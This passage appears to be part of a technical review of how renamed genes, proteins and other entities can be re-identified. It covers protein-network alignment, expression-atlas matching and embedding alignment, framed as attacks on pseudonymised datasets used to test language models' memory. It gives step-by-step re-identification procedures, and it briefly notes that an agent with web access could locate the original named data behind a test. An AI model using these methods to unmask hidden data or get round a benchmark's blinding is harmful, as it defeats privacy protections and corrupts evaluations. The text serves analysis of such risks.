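The number 0.338 is Otter's constant, which comes from counting trees (graphs without loops). The algorithm builds each node's signature by counting trees of many shapes rooted at it. A larger tree is less likely to survive in both copies, and each additional edge multiplies its signal strength by ρ². But each additional edge also multiplies the number of possible shapes by about 1/0.338 = 2.96. The combined signal grows with tree size only if ρ² × 2.96 is greater than 1. At s = 0.5 the product is 0.74, so the signal fades as the trees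 get larger.

Counts of different trees also interfere with one another because the trees overlap. Mao and colleagues therefore count only "chandeliers", trees whose root has several long wires, each ending in a differently shaped bulb. This restriction limits the interference and leaves almost as many shapes to count.

The gap does little to protect a renamed dataset, because a missing guarantee doesn't prove that matching is hard. The theorem concerns only attackers who start with nothing but the two graphs, and a few anchors make matching easier, as they did for the social networks. An attacker can also use programs that work well on real data, even without a proof that they will succeed.

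### Why protein networks don't fit the model

In the random model, most nodes have roughly average degree. BioGRID's 2018 human network had a mean degree of 32.8. In a random graph of that size, the best-connected protein would have about 60 partners, but in BioGRID it had 2,385. Hubs like this help an attacker start, while the many proteins with only one or two partners remain hard to identify. A mean degree above 20 therefore doesn't imply that all the names are recoverable.

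Proteins also form complexes, groups that work together and tend to share partners. Two members of a complex may differ by only a few edges, so a little noise makes them hard to distinguish, as happened when the small graph lost B-C. Errors are not random either. An unstudied protein may be missing nearly all its edges, while two databases that copied from the same papers will match almost entirely. The two graphs may also contain different proteins, but Cullina and Kiyavash cite theoretical work that found this makes recovery only somewhat harder.

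Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *On the current failure—but bright future—of topology-driven biological network alignment*, suggest a simpler rule for real networks. Specifying one matching between two networks of 20,000 proteins each takes 257,000 bits. They conjecture that each edge supplies about one bit, so two such networks need roughly 257,000 edges in common. The table applies both rules to BioGRID's 2018 networks. The fourth column gives the number of interactions divided by the number of bits needed to match the network to another of the same size. The last column gives the smallest s at which the random model would allow full recovery, calculated as ln n divided by the mean degree.

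| Species | Proteins | Mean degree | Edges per bit needed | Smallest s in the random model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baker's yeast | 5,984 | 35.1 | 1.58 | 0.25 |
| Human | 17,200 | 32.8 | 1.30 | 0.30 |
| Fruit fly | 8,728 | 10.6 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| Mouse | 6,777 | 5.3 | 0.24 | Impossible |
| Rat | 2,391 | 3.0 | 0.15 | Impossible |

"Impossible" means that even a perfect copy would leave some nodes interchangeable. Under both rules, the yeast and human networks are exposed, and the mouse and rat networks are too sparse for full recovery. For 20,000 proteins, the one-bit rule requires 257,000 shared edges and the random model requires 99,000 (20,000 × 9.9 / 2). In a sparse random graph, a shared edge carries several bits of information. It may carry less in real networks, where edges are partly predictable from one another, but the one-bit figure is a conjecture and is a poor safety margin for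 anyone who wants to keep names hidden.

### Matching a network to a copy of itself

The interactions in a renamed dataset usually come from a public database, so the easiest and most realistic attack is to download the same release and match the two graphs. In that case s is close to 1, and symmetry may be the only protection left.

SANA, a program from Wang and colleagues' group, finds such matches by simulated annealing. It starts with a random matching, makes random changes, and keeps those that preserve more edges. It also sometimes accepts a change that preserves fewer edges, which helps it avoid getting stuck early, but it does this less often as the run goes on. Wang and colleagues report that, using only the edges, SANA aligned each protein network they tried to itself in a few minutes.

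Saraph and Milenković tested alignment when the copies differ. They aligned a network of 1,004 yeast proteins and 8,323 high-confidence interactions to copies that added up to 25% more interactions from less certain data. Because the correct matching was known, they could count how many proteins each program matched correctly, a measure called node correctness.

Their program, MAGNA, keeps a population of up to 15,000 matchings. In each generation, it combines pairs of matchings into new ones halfway between them, and keeps these along with the best half of the old population. After 2,000 generations, MAGNA matched up to about 26 times as many proteins correctly as IsoRank, up to 2.6 times as many as MI-GRAAL (a successor of GRAAL), and up to 1.2 times as many as GHOST, another aligner. At the two highest noise levels, it did best when it started from random matchings rather than another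 program's answer.

The test was somewhat easy because the copies only gained interactions. Each copy contained the whole original network, so the true matching preserved every original edge. When each graph lacks some of the other's edges, the true matching no longer has a perfect score that distinguishes it from other matchings.

Saraph and Milenković also found a useful substitute for node correctness, which an attacker can't calculate without knowing the answer. They define

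S³ = shared edges / (edges in the first graph + edges among the matched nodes of the second − shared edges),

so a perfect fit scores 1. Across their alignments, the correlation between S³ and node correctness was 0.90. An attacker can therefore judge from the graphs alone whether a matching is likely to be good.

On the same yeast network, *PROPER* tested a program that spreads matches from anchors. When the copies randomly lost 15% of their proteins and interactions, the program reached a node correctness of 0.86. But it also had sequence similarity scores for half the proteins, so the result is better evidence of how many names a partial leak can expose than of how many can be recovered from edges alone. A dataset that kept a few thousand similarity scores to named proteins would be similarly vulnerable.

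Wang and colleagues also aligned rat and mouse networks from another database, using the 13,510 proteins with a one-to-one counterpart in the other species. Each network has over 230,000 edges, and SANA easily recovered most of the pairs. This was partly because the database had filled in both networks by copying interactions from human proteins to their rodent counterparts, so SANA was in effect matching two copies of the human network. The result is poor evidence of how similar the two species are, but it shows how easily names can be recovered from a renamed dataset if its edges are inferred from a public source.

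To find out how many edges SANA needed, the researchers removed edges at random from both networks. Matchings that got most of the proteins right usually had at least as many shared edges as the one-bit rule predicts. Each run lasted an hour, so some failures may have come from an incomplete search rather than a lack of information. Their other tests make this less likely, because SANA came within 0.4% of the best possible score wherever they could calculate it.

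### Matching across species

An attacker without a named graph of the right organism might be able to use one of a related species, because related species inherit many of their proteins, and the interactions between those proteins, from common ancestors. Proteins in two species that descend from the same ancestral protein are called orthologs.

Early results were promising for whole regions of a network. *The post-genomic era of biological network alignment* reports that GRAAL aligned the yeast and human networks and found a connected region of 52 protein pairs. In that region, 98% of the yeast proteins and 67% of the human proteins take part in splicing, a step in processing RNA. The alignment recovered the region's role, but individual pairs within it can still be wrong.

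Recovering individual orthologs has been much harder. According to Wang and colleagues, researchers had published more than 50 alignment methods by 2022, and none had recovered orthologs from measured interactions alone. Almost all also used protein sequences. *Ten practical tips and tricks*, a guide to network alignment, still recommends using known orthologs and sequence similarity to help align networks across species, but careful renaming would remove both.

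In the 2022 SANA study, Wang and colleagues got further by combining many alignments instead of relying on one. They aligned each of 28 pairs of species 100 times, for an hour each time, using only the interactions. Each run produced a different matching of nearly the same quality. They then counted how many of the 100 runs matched a given pair of proteins, and treated a high count as a sign of real similarity.

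To test this, they used the networks and annotations from April 2010. When two proteins were aligned often enough and only one had a known role, they predicted that the other had the same role. They checked the predictions against the April 2020 version of the Gene Ontology, the standard catalogue of protein functions. In one large set of predictions from yeast to human, 21% of 10,917 predictions were correct when at least four matching runs were required, and 62% of 2,961 were correct when at least 29 were required.

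Wang and colleagues' best results had an area under the precision-recall curve of about 0.4. This measure combines the fraction of predictions that are correct with the fraction of correct answers the method finds, and a perfect method scores 1. They call the work a proof of concept. Many of the strongest results used annotations based on physical interaction. Curators often use that type of evidence to record only that a protein binds other proteins, so some of the successful predictions may be very general.

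One of the later predictions shows that a match can get a protein's name wrong and still indicate its role. In 13 of 100 runs, the mouse protein SHANK3 was paired with the human protein CAND1. The two have no detectable sequence similarity and no known common ancestor, so the match is wrong as a re-identification. But it led to the prediction that CAND1 is found in the membrane of the cilium, a hair-like structure on the cell, and Wang and colleagues found support for this in the literature on human cells.

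Repeated runs would also help an attacker who had a graph of the right species. Pairs that appear in almost every run are probably safe to name, and the rest can stay blank. *Exact p-values for global network alignments via combinatorial analysis* found that an alignment predicts new shared functions better when its existing ones are less likely to have arisen by chance, so that likelihood is another guide to confidence.

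Machine learning can also use known pairs. *Supervised biological network alignment with graph neural networks* presents GraNA, which learns from pairs of proteins with the same known function and then looks for more such pairs in humans and four model organisms. The researchers kept the test proteins out of the training set, so the program had to generalise. For someone trying to re-identify a renamed dataset, the training pairs would work much like anchors.

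### Human attention in the graph

An interaction graph also reflects which proteins people chose to study. In April 2020, BioGRID held 368,005 interactions for humans and only 22,903 for mice. This 16-fold difference comes mostly from research effort rather than from differences in cell complexity. According to the SANA study, the human network had been growing by about 30% a year for a decade, with no sign of levelling off.

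The same thing happens within a species. Researchers run more experiments on a protein linked to cancer than on an obscure one, and each experiment can add partners to the protein's record. Suppose two proteins each have 40 real partners, and two databases independently record 80% of the first protein's partners and 10% of the second's. Each database will list about 32 partners for the first and four for the second. The databases will share about 26 of the first protein's partners (40 × 0.8²), but only 0.4 of the second's (40 × 0.1²).

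Well-known proteins are therefore easier to re-identify. Their high degree makes them likely anchors, and their many shared edges confirm the match. This is a problem for a test of a model's memory, which mainly needs to hide the well-known names.

Some databases reflect human attention more directly. STRING, a widely used collection of protein associations, separately scores several kinds of evidence, including laboratory experiments, similar expression patterns and text mining. The text-mining score rises when papers mention two proteins together. An edge based on this score may reflect a real interaction or just a popular comparison, but it still derives from human writing after the proteins' names are replaced.

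This matters most for a training set that is meant to contain as little about people as possible. STRING's combined score includes text mining, so if the graph uses that score, it has to be recalculated from the other channels after the text-mining column is dropped. Curated databases need checking too, because their entries also come from papers and cover only what somebody chose to investigate.

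Systematic screens reduce the problem. The screens for the Human Reference Interactome (HuRI) tested most human proteins against one another with the same basic method, in which engineered yeast cells grow only if two proteins bind. A famous protein gets no more tests than an obscure one, and a missing edge means that the pair was probably tested and no binding was detected. The method still misses some interactions because some proteins don't behave normally in yeast, and a single screen finds only part of the real network.

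A graph from a screen is also harder to re-identify for an attacker who has only a graph drawn from the literature, because the two graphs share fewer edges. This lowers s, much as deliberately adding noise to the edges would. But HuRI is public and its proteins are named, so a renamed copy of HuRI is as easy to match as any other exact copy.

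## Recovering names from expression patterns and other measurements

An attacker can recover gene names from an expression table without an interaction graph by comparing each gene's row of measurements with an atlas, a public table of named genes and their activity across many tissues. If only one gene in the atlas matches, the attacker can assign its name to the unnamed gene.

### How much information a name needs

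Identifying one gene out of 20,000 takes log₂ 20,000, or about 14.3 bits, where each bit halves the list of candidates. A table that records each gene as silent, low or high in each of ten tissues allows 3¹⁰ = 59,049 patterns, or 15.8 bits, so ten coarse measurements seem enough to identify any gene.

Even in the ideal case, where each gene's pattern is random and all patterns are equally likely, about 29% of the genes would share a pattern with at least one other gene. Sharing would almost disappear with 20 tissues, which allow about 3.5 billion patterns.

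Real data contain less information than this count suggests, partly because many genes are silent in most tissues. If each gene had an 80% chance of being silent in a given tissue, a 10% chance of low expression and a 10% chance of high expression, each tissue would supply an average of 0.92 bits instead of 1.58, and ten tissues would supply 9.2 bits. About 2,100 genes (20,000 × 0.8¹⁰) would be silent in all ten tissues and therefore impossible to tell apart.

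Measurement errors also reduce the information each tissue provides. If one reading in ten were assigned the wrong level, even a tissue in which all three levels were equally common would provide only about 1.02 bits. Genes that work together also tend to have similar patterns, and similar tissues, such as two parts of the brain, provide largely the same information.

Public atlases, however, offer far more than ten coarse measurements. *A comprehensive investigation of the mRNA and protein level of ACE2* reports that the Genotype-Tissue Expression project (GTEx) has 11,688 samples from 53 human tissues. *The position of the longest intron is related to biological functions* describes a single Human Protein Atlas file with each gene's expression level in 55 tissues, and *Determinants of pleiotropy and monotonic gene dosage responses across human traits* used another with averages for 81 cell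 types. The values are also continuous, so each can carry more information than a choice among three levels.

### Genes that a single measurement identifies

Some genes can be identified without an atlas. If a table labels its samples as male or female, comparing the two groups is enough to find XIST. Its RNA shuts down one of the two X chromosomes in female cells, so female samples normally have plenty of it and male samples have almost none. Genes on the Y chromosome, such as RPS4Y1 and DDX3Y, show the reverse pattern. These genes can still be found without the sex labels, because a handful of Y genes will be active together in some samples and XIST will be active only in the others.

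Few genes differ strongly in expression between the sexes, so a strong difference sharply shortens the list of candidates. Johansen, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-species consensus atlas of the primate basal ganglia*, compared thousands of genes between the sexes in brain regions that help control movement. In any one group of cells, at most 30 of them differed at least twofold.

A row with extremely high values in whole blood and far lower ones elsewhere almost certainly belongs to a haemoglobin gene, though it may be hard to say which one. HBA1 and HBA2, for example, make identical proteins in the same cells, so they are close to an anonymity set of two. The rhodopsin gene, RHO, is similarly easy to spot in retinal data because it is so active in rod cells.

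A language model may have memorized such fingerprints. On Zhang and Li's six questions about marker genes, the Claude agents were right 96% of the time with real names and no data, so they had learned which genes go with which cells. Naming a hidden gene from its cell type is harder than choosing among four options, though probably not much harder for a gene as distinctive as RHO. The experiment did not score guesses at hidden names.

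Other measurements can identify a gene just as well. According to Cuccarese, a mutation frequency of about 42% effectively identifies KRAS in colorectal cancer. It can do so because so few genes are mutated in that many tumours. Even a yes-or-no column can rule out most candidates. The drug-target tables in the same study flag genes with significantly many mutations. In acute myeloid leukaemia, a "yes" reduces 20,000 candidates to 30, which provides 9.4 of the 14.3 bits needed to identify a gene. In colorectal cancer, where 300 genes have the flag, it provides 6.1 bits.

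Exact values copied from public sources are even riskier. One column in these tables is pLI, a score for how poorly people tolerate losing one working copy of a gene. The score comes from gnomAD, a public database that lists it by gene. If the table keeps enough decimal places, an attacker can use the value to look up the gene, much like an accession number.

Cuccarese calls this problem structural leakage and compares it to describing a smartphone company with a market value of $3 trillion and 30% margins, which is obviously Apple. Rescaling the values does not always prevent it, because the genes stay in the same order, so the most frequently mutated gene in a tumour type is still at the top.

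### Matching a whole table to a named atlas

Most genes have no single giveaway, so the attacker has to compare complete profiles. With labelled tissues, the procedure is as follows:

1. Keep the tissues that both tables cover, average the samples for each tissue, and take logarithms so that a few huge values don't dominate.
2. Rescale the tables so that each tissue has a similar spread of values in both. This removes some of the differences between laboratories.
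3. Correlate every renamed profile with every named one. For 20,000 genes this means 400 million correlations, which an ordinary computer can handle.
4. Solve the assignment problem, which means finding the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation.
5. Check the pairing against co-expression, the tendency of certain genes to rise and fall together. If two pseudonyms have similar profiles, the genes assigned to them should have similar profiles in the atlas as well.

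The fourth step is much easier than matching two interaction graphs. The score for one pair doesn't depend on the other pairs, so standard methods can find the best pairing exactly in polynomial time.

In the following example, all values are made up and on a logarithmic scale. The four genes named in the atlas are GFAP, typical of the brain; TNNT2, typical of the heart; and FGA and FGB, which encode two parts of a clotting protein made in the liver. The lower four rows come from a renamed dataset.

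| Gene or pseudonym | Brain | Heart | Liver | Lung |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GFAP | 10 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| TNNT2 | 1 | 11 | 1 | 2 |
| FGA | 0 | 1 | 12 | 2 |
| FGB | 0 | 1 | 13 | 1 |
| B6XW4N | 9 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| V9TC3H | 2 | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| Q2LM8D | 1 | 1 | 11 | 1 |
| Z5JR7P | 0 | 2 | 12 | 1 |

The correlations between the two sets of profiles are:

| | GFAP | TNNT2 | FGA | FGB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B6XW4N | 0.972 | −0.492 | −0.381 | −0.343 |
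| V9TC3H | −0.121 | 0.983 | −0.520 | −0.492 |
| Q2LM8D | −0.382 | −0.378 | 0.989 | 0.997 |
| Z5JR7P | −0.488 | −0.250 | 0.989 | 0.996 |

B6XW4N is clearly GFAP, and V9TC3H TNNT2. The other two pseudonyms both fit FGB best, but only one can have it. The assignment gives FGB to Q2LM8D and FGA to Z5JR7P, but its total is only about 0.001 higher than that of the opposite choice. Changing Q2LM8D's lung value from 1 to 2 would reverse the result.

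The attacker can therefore be confident of two names but has little better than even odds on the other two, FGA and FGB, as with interchangeable nodes in an interaction graph. Co-expression may not distinguish FGA from FGB, because they mostly rise and fall with the same other genes, but data from more tissues or cell types might. The attacker already knows from the table that both are liver genes.

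For other genes, co-expression can extend a partial match. *Coexpression enhances cross-species integration of single-cell RNA sequencing across diverse plant species* describes a way to score pairs of genes from two species by their ten closest co-expression partners. The partners come from a set of anchor genes, whose counterparts are already known. An attacker could use the most confident matches from the fourth step as anchors.

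How well the check works depends on the data. *Comparison and consolidation of microarray data sets of human tissue expression* compared the co-expression of 6,685 genes in four datasets. Every pair of datasets agreed more than randomised data did, but the two that agreed most closely used the same kind of measuring chip.

### When the tissues or cells have pseudonyms too

Giving pseudonyms to the tissues removes the shared columns that the correlations rely on. *CO-Optimal Transport* (2020) presents a method that can match the rows and columns of two tables at the same time. For two tables x and y, it minimises

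Σ (x_ik − y_jl)² × S_ij × G_kl, summed over all i, j, k and l,

where x_ik is the level of gene k in sample i, S_ij is how strongly the method matches sample i to sample j, and G_kl is how strongly it matches gene k to gene l. The sum is small when matched genes have similar levels in matched samples. The total weight given to each sample and gene is fixed, so setting all the matches to zero is not an option.

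The program can start with a rough guess at one set of matches. It finds the best gene matches for the current sample matches, then the best sample matches for those gene matches, and repeats until neither changes. It can end with a wrong answer if the initial guess is poor or the data are too symmetrical.

In *Revisiting invariances and introducing priors in Gromov-Wasserstein distances*, Demetci, Redko and colleagues (2023) added a second term to CO-Optimal Transport, which favours sample matches that preserve the distances between samples. They tested the method on cells with measurements of 25 proteins as well as gene activity. Without any known pairs, it matched 19 of the 25 proteins to the genes that encode them, compared with 15 for CO-Optimal Transport alone. The method therefore recovered correspondences without names or sequences, but on a far smaller scale than a whole genome.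 The two kinds of measurement also came from the same cells, although the method was not given the matches between cells.

Chemists face the same task when they compare studies of metabolites, each of which can detect thousands of unidentified signals. *Optimal transport for automatic alignment of untargeted metabolomic data* describes GromovMatcher, a program that matches these signals between studies. It looks for signals that have similar correlations with the others, and also uses their mass and the time they take to pass through the instrument. An attacker with renamed genes lacks these two physical measurements, unless the dataset includes something similar, such as gene length.

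An attacker can also recognise a few marker genes first and use them to label the cells. This works better for broad cell types than for fine ones. French, Suresh and Gillis (2025), in *Cluster replicability in single-cell and single-nucleus atlases of the mouse brain*, tested the published markers for 5,322 clusters of similar brain cells. The markers usually distinguished cells in the intended cluster from those in the brain as a whole, but they fit the intended cluster better than every other cluster in only 304 cases.

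### How closely two datasets agree

No one seems to have published an experiment in which they renamed every gene in a human expression table and tried to recover the names using GTEx or the Human Protein Atlas, so estimates of how well this would work have to rely on comparisons between datasets that kept their gene names.

Names are easiest to recover when the renamed dataset came from the atlas itself. Its counts are unchanged, so an attacker with the original file can match most rows by their totals, even if the cells have been shuffled. Reprocessing the raw data also offers little protection. *Recounting the FANTOM CAGE-Associated Transcriptome* recalculated GTEx expression levels using a different catalogue of genes, and the median correlation with the earlier values was at least 0.986.

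The same danger applies to any public study that an attacker can recognise. Zhang and Li's models identified the eye-disease study from its background text, and an agent with web access could then have searched for the original data with the names attached.

Expression data for the same tissue agree well across laboratories. Danielsson, James and colleagues (2015), in *Assessing the consistency of public human tissue RNA-seq data sets*, found that after simple preprocessing, brain, heart and kidney samples grouped by tissue rather than by laboratory. *Calling genotypes from public RNA-sequencing data enables identification of genetic variants* reports a similar result for 4,978 public sequencing runs.

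But these results compare the columns of a table, showing that one liver sample resembles another when the genes are already lined up. To recover a gene's name, an attacker has to match rows, which requires the gene's profile in one dataset to be closer to its own profile in the other than to any other gene's.

French and colleagues come closest to testing this. They compared two mouse brain atlases of over 4 million cells each, one from whole cells and one from cell nuclei. They paired 2,009 clusters across the atlases using 3,534 genes. They then tested, for each of the remaining 17,450 genes, whether its levels across the clusters correlated better with its own levels in the other atlas than with any other gene's.

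The gene itself was the best match in 34.8% of cases. On average, it ranked higher than 94.9% of the alternatives, with about 890 genes ahead of it. Using more clusters helped surprisingly little, since the gene was already the best match in 27% of cases with a tenth of the clusters.

An attacker could do worse than 34.8%, because French and colleagues used named genes to pair the clusters. If both the genes and the cells had pseudonyms, the attacker would have to pair the clusters another way.

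There are also reasons to expect a better result. French and colleagues considered each gene separately, whereas a one-to-one assignment would prevent two pseudonyms from taking the same name. Their correlations also ignored each gene's average activity, which had a correlation of 0.98 between the atlases, compared with an average of 0.357 for the profiles of individual genes. If these averages roughly follow a bell curve, they provide a little over two bits of information, enough to cut a list of candidate names to about a fifth of its length.

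The correlation between sets of expression measurements also depends on the measuring method. *Quantitative Expression Profile of Distinct Functional Regions in the Adult Mouse Brain* compared one set of measurements with three others and found correlations of 0.88, 0.77 and 0.45. Some genes are much more consistent across datasets than others. *LaminaRGeneVis* reports a correlation of 0.916 for the gene RELN between two datasets on the layers of the human cortex. This is in the 91st percentile of all genes, so most genes would be harder to match than RELN.

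Datasets still disagree when their values are reduced to "expressed" or "not expressed". *Comprehensive comparison of large-scale tissue expression datasets* examined 3,254 genes in five tissues. Of the 14,504 links between a gene and a tissue, 39.2% appeared in all five datasets and 65.8% in at least four. Much of the disagreement came from one older dataset. An attack that required identical patterns would miss many genes, so the matching procedure looks for the best fit.

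### Using an atlas of another species

An atlas of a related species can shorten the list of candidates, but it often leaves too many for a confident match. Suresh, Crow and colleagues (2023), in *Comparative single-cell transcriptomic analysis of primate brains highlights human-specific regulatory evolution*, compared 14,131 genes across 57 types of brain cell in humans and four other primates. They ranked each gene's counterpart in the other species against all other genes by how similar its expression profile was. A score of 1 means the counterpart ranked first, and 0.5 is the score expected by chance.

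The average score was 0.88, and 47% of genes scored above 0.95. These scores are strong evidence that evolution has preserved expression patterns, but a score of 0.95 still means that about 700 genes rank above the correct one. The average was 0.93 between humans and great apes, and 0.80 between humans and marmosets.

A gene doesn't have to be specific to one kind of cell to be recognisable. GAD1, which is active only in inhibitory neurons, had a perfect score, but so did ADAM10, which is active throughout the tissue. Specific genes are easier to match on average, though. Johansen and colleagues used the same kind of score for 11,432 genes in the basal ganglia:

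| Expression in the basal ganglia | Score above 0.75 | Score below 0.75 | Share above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific to certain cell groups | 941 | 834 | 53% |
| Broad | 2,719 | 6,938 | 28% |

Genes that mark a cell type are often well known, so famous names are among the easier ones to recover from expression patterns, as they are from interaction graphs.

Demetci and colleagues report a much more successful match across a greater evolutionary distance, between brain data from mice and bearded lizards, which share 10,816 genes of common descent. Their method aligned the genes with 73.5% accuracy when given no known pairs of genes or cells, and with 93.8% accuracy when given the cell types. If the method works this well on other data, renaming both the genes and the cells offers little protection. But 73.5% is hard to reconcile with the 34.8% that French and colleagues found within a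 single species, where matching should be easier. The two studies used different methods and data, and someone would need to repeat the lizard result on other datasets before relying on it.

Sometimes the best match has the wrong name for a biological reason. *Cross-species analysis of biological networks by Bayesian alignment* matched the human gene HMGN1 to the mouse gene Parp2. Mice also have an HMGN1 gene, but it shows little co-expression with the group of genes that human HMGN1 belongs to, whereas Parp2 fits the group well. The alignment score was 25.1 for Parp2 and −12.4 for mouse HMGN1. As with SHANK3 and CAND1, the match is still informative about the gene's role.

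Even role recovery from expression can be imprecise. *Identifying metabolic enzymes with multiple types of association evidence* used co-expression to search for the *E. coli* gene that encodes each known enzyme. The right gene was among the top 50 candidates for 27% of enzymes, or 36% when the researchers added data from related yeast genes. Co-expression can suggest which process a renamed gene belongs to, but it often leaves several dozen candidates for a particular step.

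## Recovering names from co-occurrence

Some genes appear together in papers, and some species appear together in soil or stool samples, far more often than chance would predict. Renaming can leave these patterns intact. An attacker who has a similar collection with its names still attached can then try to recover the missing names by matching the patterns in the two collections.

### What renaming does to the counts

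A co-occurrence count is the number of documents, sentences or samples that contain both of two entities. Common entities have high counts with almost everything, so researchers often convert the counts to pointwise mutual information, or PMI. It measures how much more or less often a pair appears together than chance would predict. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) gives the formula as

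PMI(a, b) = log (P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))),

where P(a) is the share of documents that contain a, and P(a, b) is the share that contain both. With logarithms to base 2, a PMI of 0 matches chance, 1 means twice as often as chance, and −1 means half as often.

Suppose a collection has eight documents. Three mention TP53 and MDM2, one mentions only TP53, two mention the haemoglobin genes HBB and HBA1, one mentions only HBB, and one mentions TP53 and HBB.

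| Pair | Documents with both | Expected by chance | PMI, real names | PMI, global renaming | PMI, per-document renaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TP53 and MDM2 | 3 | 1.9 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 3.00 |
| HBB and HBA1 | 2 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| TP53 and HBB | 1 | 2.5 | −1.32 | −1.32 | 3.00 |

Global renaming changes only the labels, so every count stays the same. Under per-document renaming, no pseudonym appears in more than one document. The six documents that mention two genes now contain six different pairs of pseudonyms, and each pair has a PMI of log₂ 8 = 3, whichever genes they stand for. We can therefore no longer use PMI to tell which genes tend to appear together.

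Embeddings preserve much of the information in these counts. *Word Translation Without Parallel Data* (Conneau, Lample and colleagues, 2017) cites a proof by Levy and Goldberg that skip-gram with negative sampling, a popular way to learn word embeddings, in effect compresses a table of PMI values into a short list of numbers for each word. Running this method on globally renamed text should therefore give K4VZ9Q much the same neighbours as TP53 would have had. fastText is a partial exception because it also uses fragments of each word's spelling, and the fragments of a random token are noise.

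### Aligning two embeddings with anchors

An attacker with one renamed embedding and one named embedding can't compare their coordinates directly. Training starts from random numbers, so even two runs on the same text can produce the same arrangement of points in different orientations. The attacker can use anchors to work out how to rotate one arrangement to fit the other.

Let the columns of a matrix X be the anchors' vectors in the renamed embedding, and let the columns of Y be their vectors in the named one, in the same order. The orthogonal Procrustes problem is to find the orthogonal matrix W (a rotation, possibly with a reflection) that makes WX as close as possible to Y. The solution is

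W = UVᵀ, where UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of YXᵀ.

This decomposition splits any matrix into a rotation or reflection (Vᵀ), a stretch along the axes (Σ) and another rotation or reflection (U). W leaves out Σ, so it preserves all distances within the renamed embedding.

In a two-dimensional example, one anchor lies at (1, 0) in the renamed embedding and (0, 1) in the named one, and a second lies at (0, 2) in the renamed embedding and (−2, 0) in the named one. YXᵀ then has the rows (0, −4) and (1, 0), and W, with the rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), is a quarter turn anticlockwise. W moves a pseudonym at (1, 1) to (−1, 1), and the attacker looks for the named gene nearest that point.

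Real embeddings often have hundreds of dimensions, so a few anchors leave much of the rotation undetermined. An attacker can get around this by using the most confident matches as further anchors and repeating the calculation. Conneau and colleagues mention an earlier translation method that gave good results from as few as twenty known word pairs.

Picking the nearest name also causes trouble, because in many dimensions a few points, called hubs, are the nearest neighbours of a great many others. Several pseudonyms would then get the same name. To correct for this, Conneau and colleagues score each pair of vectors by

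2 cos(Wx, y) − r(Wx) − r(y),

where cos is the cosine similarity, and each r is a vector's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the other embedding. A hub has a high r, which lowers its score. For English words translated into Esperanto with the help of a dictionary, the correction raised accuracy from 22.1% to 29.3%.

### Aligning without anchors

Without anchors, the attacker can still compare distances. If two pseudonyms lie close together and far from a third, the right names should do the same. Gromov-Wasserstein matching looks for the matches T that minimise

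Σ (d_ik − d′_jl)² × T_ij × T_kl, summed over all i, j, k and l,

where d_ik is the distance between pseudonyms i and k, d′_jl is the distance between names j and l, and T_ij is how strongly the method matches pseudonym i to name j. *Gromov-Wasserstein Alignment of Word Embedding Spaces* (2018) applied it to words in different languages. It resembles matching two interaction graphs, with distances in place of edges.

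Symmetry limits both tasks. *Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations* (Syrota, Lopez I Serrano and colleagues, 2026) proves that the correct alignment is the only perfect one exactly when the data have no symmetry. A symmetry is a rearrangement of the points that preserves every distance and the overall distribution, much like swapping two interchangeable nodes. The paper also proves that nearly all smooth distributions have no symmetry. But the theorem assumes ideal distances on continuous data, and an embedding of 20,000 genes has noisy distances and many near-duplicates. A program can also miss the best alignment, because there are many worse ones that no small change improves.

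Adversarial alignment takes another route. Conneau and colleagues' version works as follows:

1. Train a program, the discriminator, to tell rotated vectors from one embedding apart from vectors in the other.
2. Adjust W to make the discriminator fail, and keep alternating between the two until the clouds of points roughly overlap.
3. Take common words that are each other's nearest neighbours, and treat them as anchors.
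4. Recalculate W from these anchors with the Procrustes formula.

They also found a way to judge the result without a dictionary. The average similarity between 10,000 common words and their proposed translations rose and fell with the true accuracy, so an attacker could use it to choose the best of several attempts.

### Words in two languages

Conneau and colleagues tested the method on translation, using embeddings of 200,000 words per language trained on separate Wikipedias. They gave the method no information about which words corresponded. Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018), in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, then tried it on languages that differ more from English. The table gives the percentage of words for which the top answer was a correct translation. For anchors, Conneau and colleagues used a dictionary of 5,000 words, and Søgaard and colleagues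 used words spelled the same in both languages.

| English to | Source | Without anchors (%) | With anchors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Conneau and colleagues | 81.7 | 81.4 |
| Russian | Conneau and colleagues | 44.0 | 51.7 |
| Chinese | Conneau and colleagues | 32.5 | 42.7 |
| Hungarian | Søgaard and colleagues | 45.1 | 46.6 |
| Greek | Søgaard and colleagues | 0.1 | 43.0 |
| Estonian | Søgaard and colleagues | 0.0 | 31.5 |
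| Finnish | Søgaard and colleagues | 0.1 | 28.0 |

The failures were partly due to chance, since about one run in ten for Greek, Estonian and Finnish did as well as Turkish, which scored 32.7%. In *A Simple and Effective Approach to Robust Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2020) attribute such failures to a minimum accuracy that the first rough matching must reach before later rounds can improve on it. They report that methods of this type still scored 0% on many distant pairs, such as English and Japanese. The anchor threshold in Narayanan and Shmatikov's social networks was similarly abrupt.

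The kind of text mattered as much as the language. Søgaard and colleagues trained embeddings on Wikipedia, parliamentary proceedings and medical documents. English and Spanish embeddings aligned well when both were trained on the same kind of text, but accuracy was close to zero when they were trained on different kinds. Accuracy also fell from 81.9% to 0.0% when the Spanish embedding was trained with a different algorithm.

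The most informative experiment for renamed data is Conneau and colleagues' alignment of English with English. The alignment was perfect when both embeddings came from the same text and differed only in their random start. It was worse between Wikipedia and Gigaword, another large collection, especially for rare words. Names are therefore likely to be far easier to recover from a renamed copy of public abstracts than from renamed text from an unusual private source, and well-known genes are likely to be easier to recover than obscure ones. The embedding algorithm is less of an obstacle than it was for Spanish, because an attacker who has the renamed text can train both embeddings the same way.

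### Passages, pictures and brain scans

Later work aligned embeddings of whole passages. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) imagined a thief who has a database of text embeddings but neither the text nor the model that produced them. Their program, vec2vec, translates the vectors into the embedding space of a model the thief has. It uses discriminators, and it requires that translation preserve the similarities between vectors and that a vector translated there and back end up where it began.

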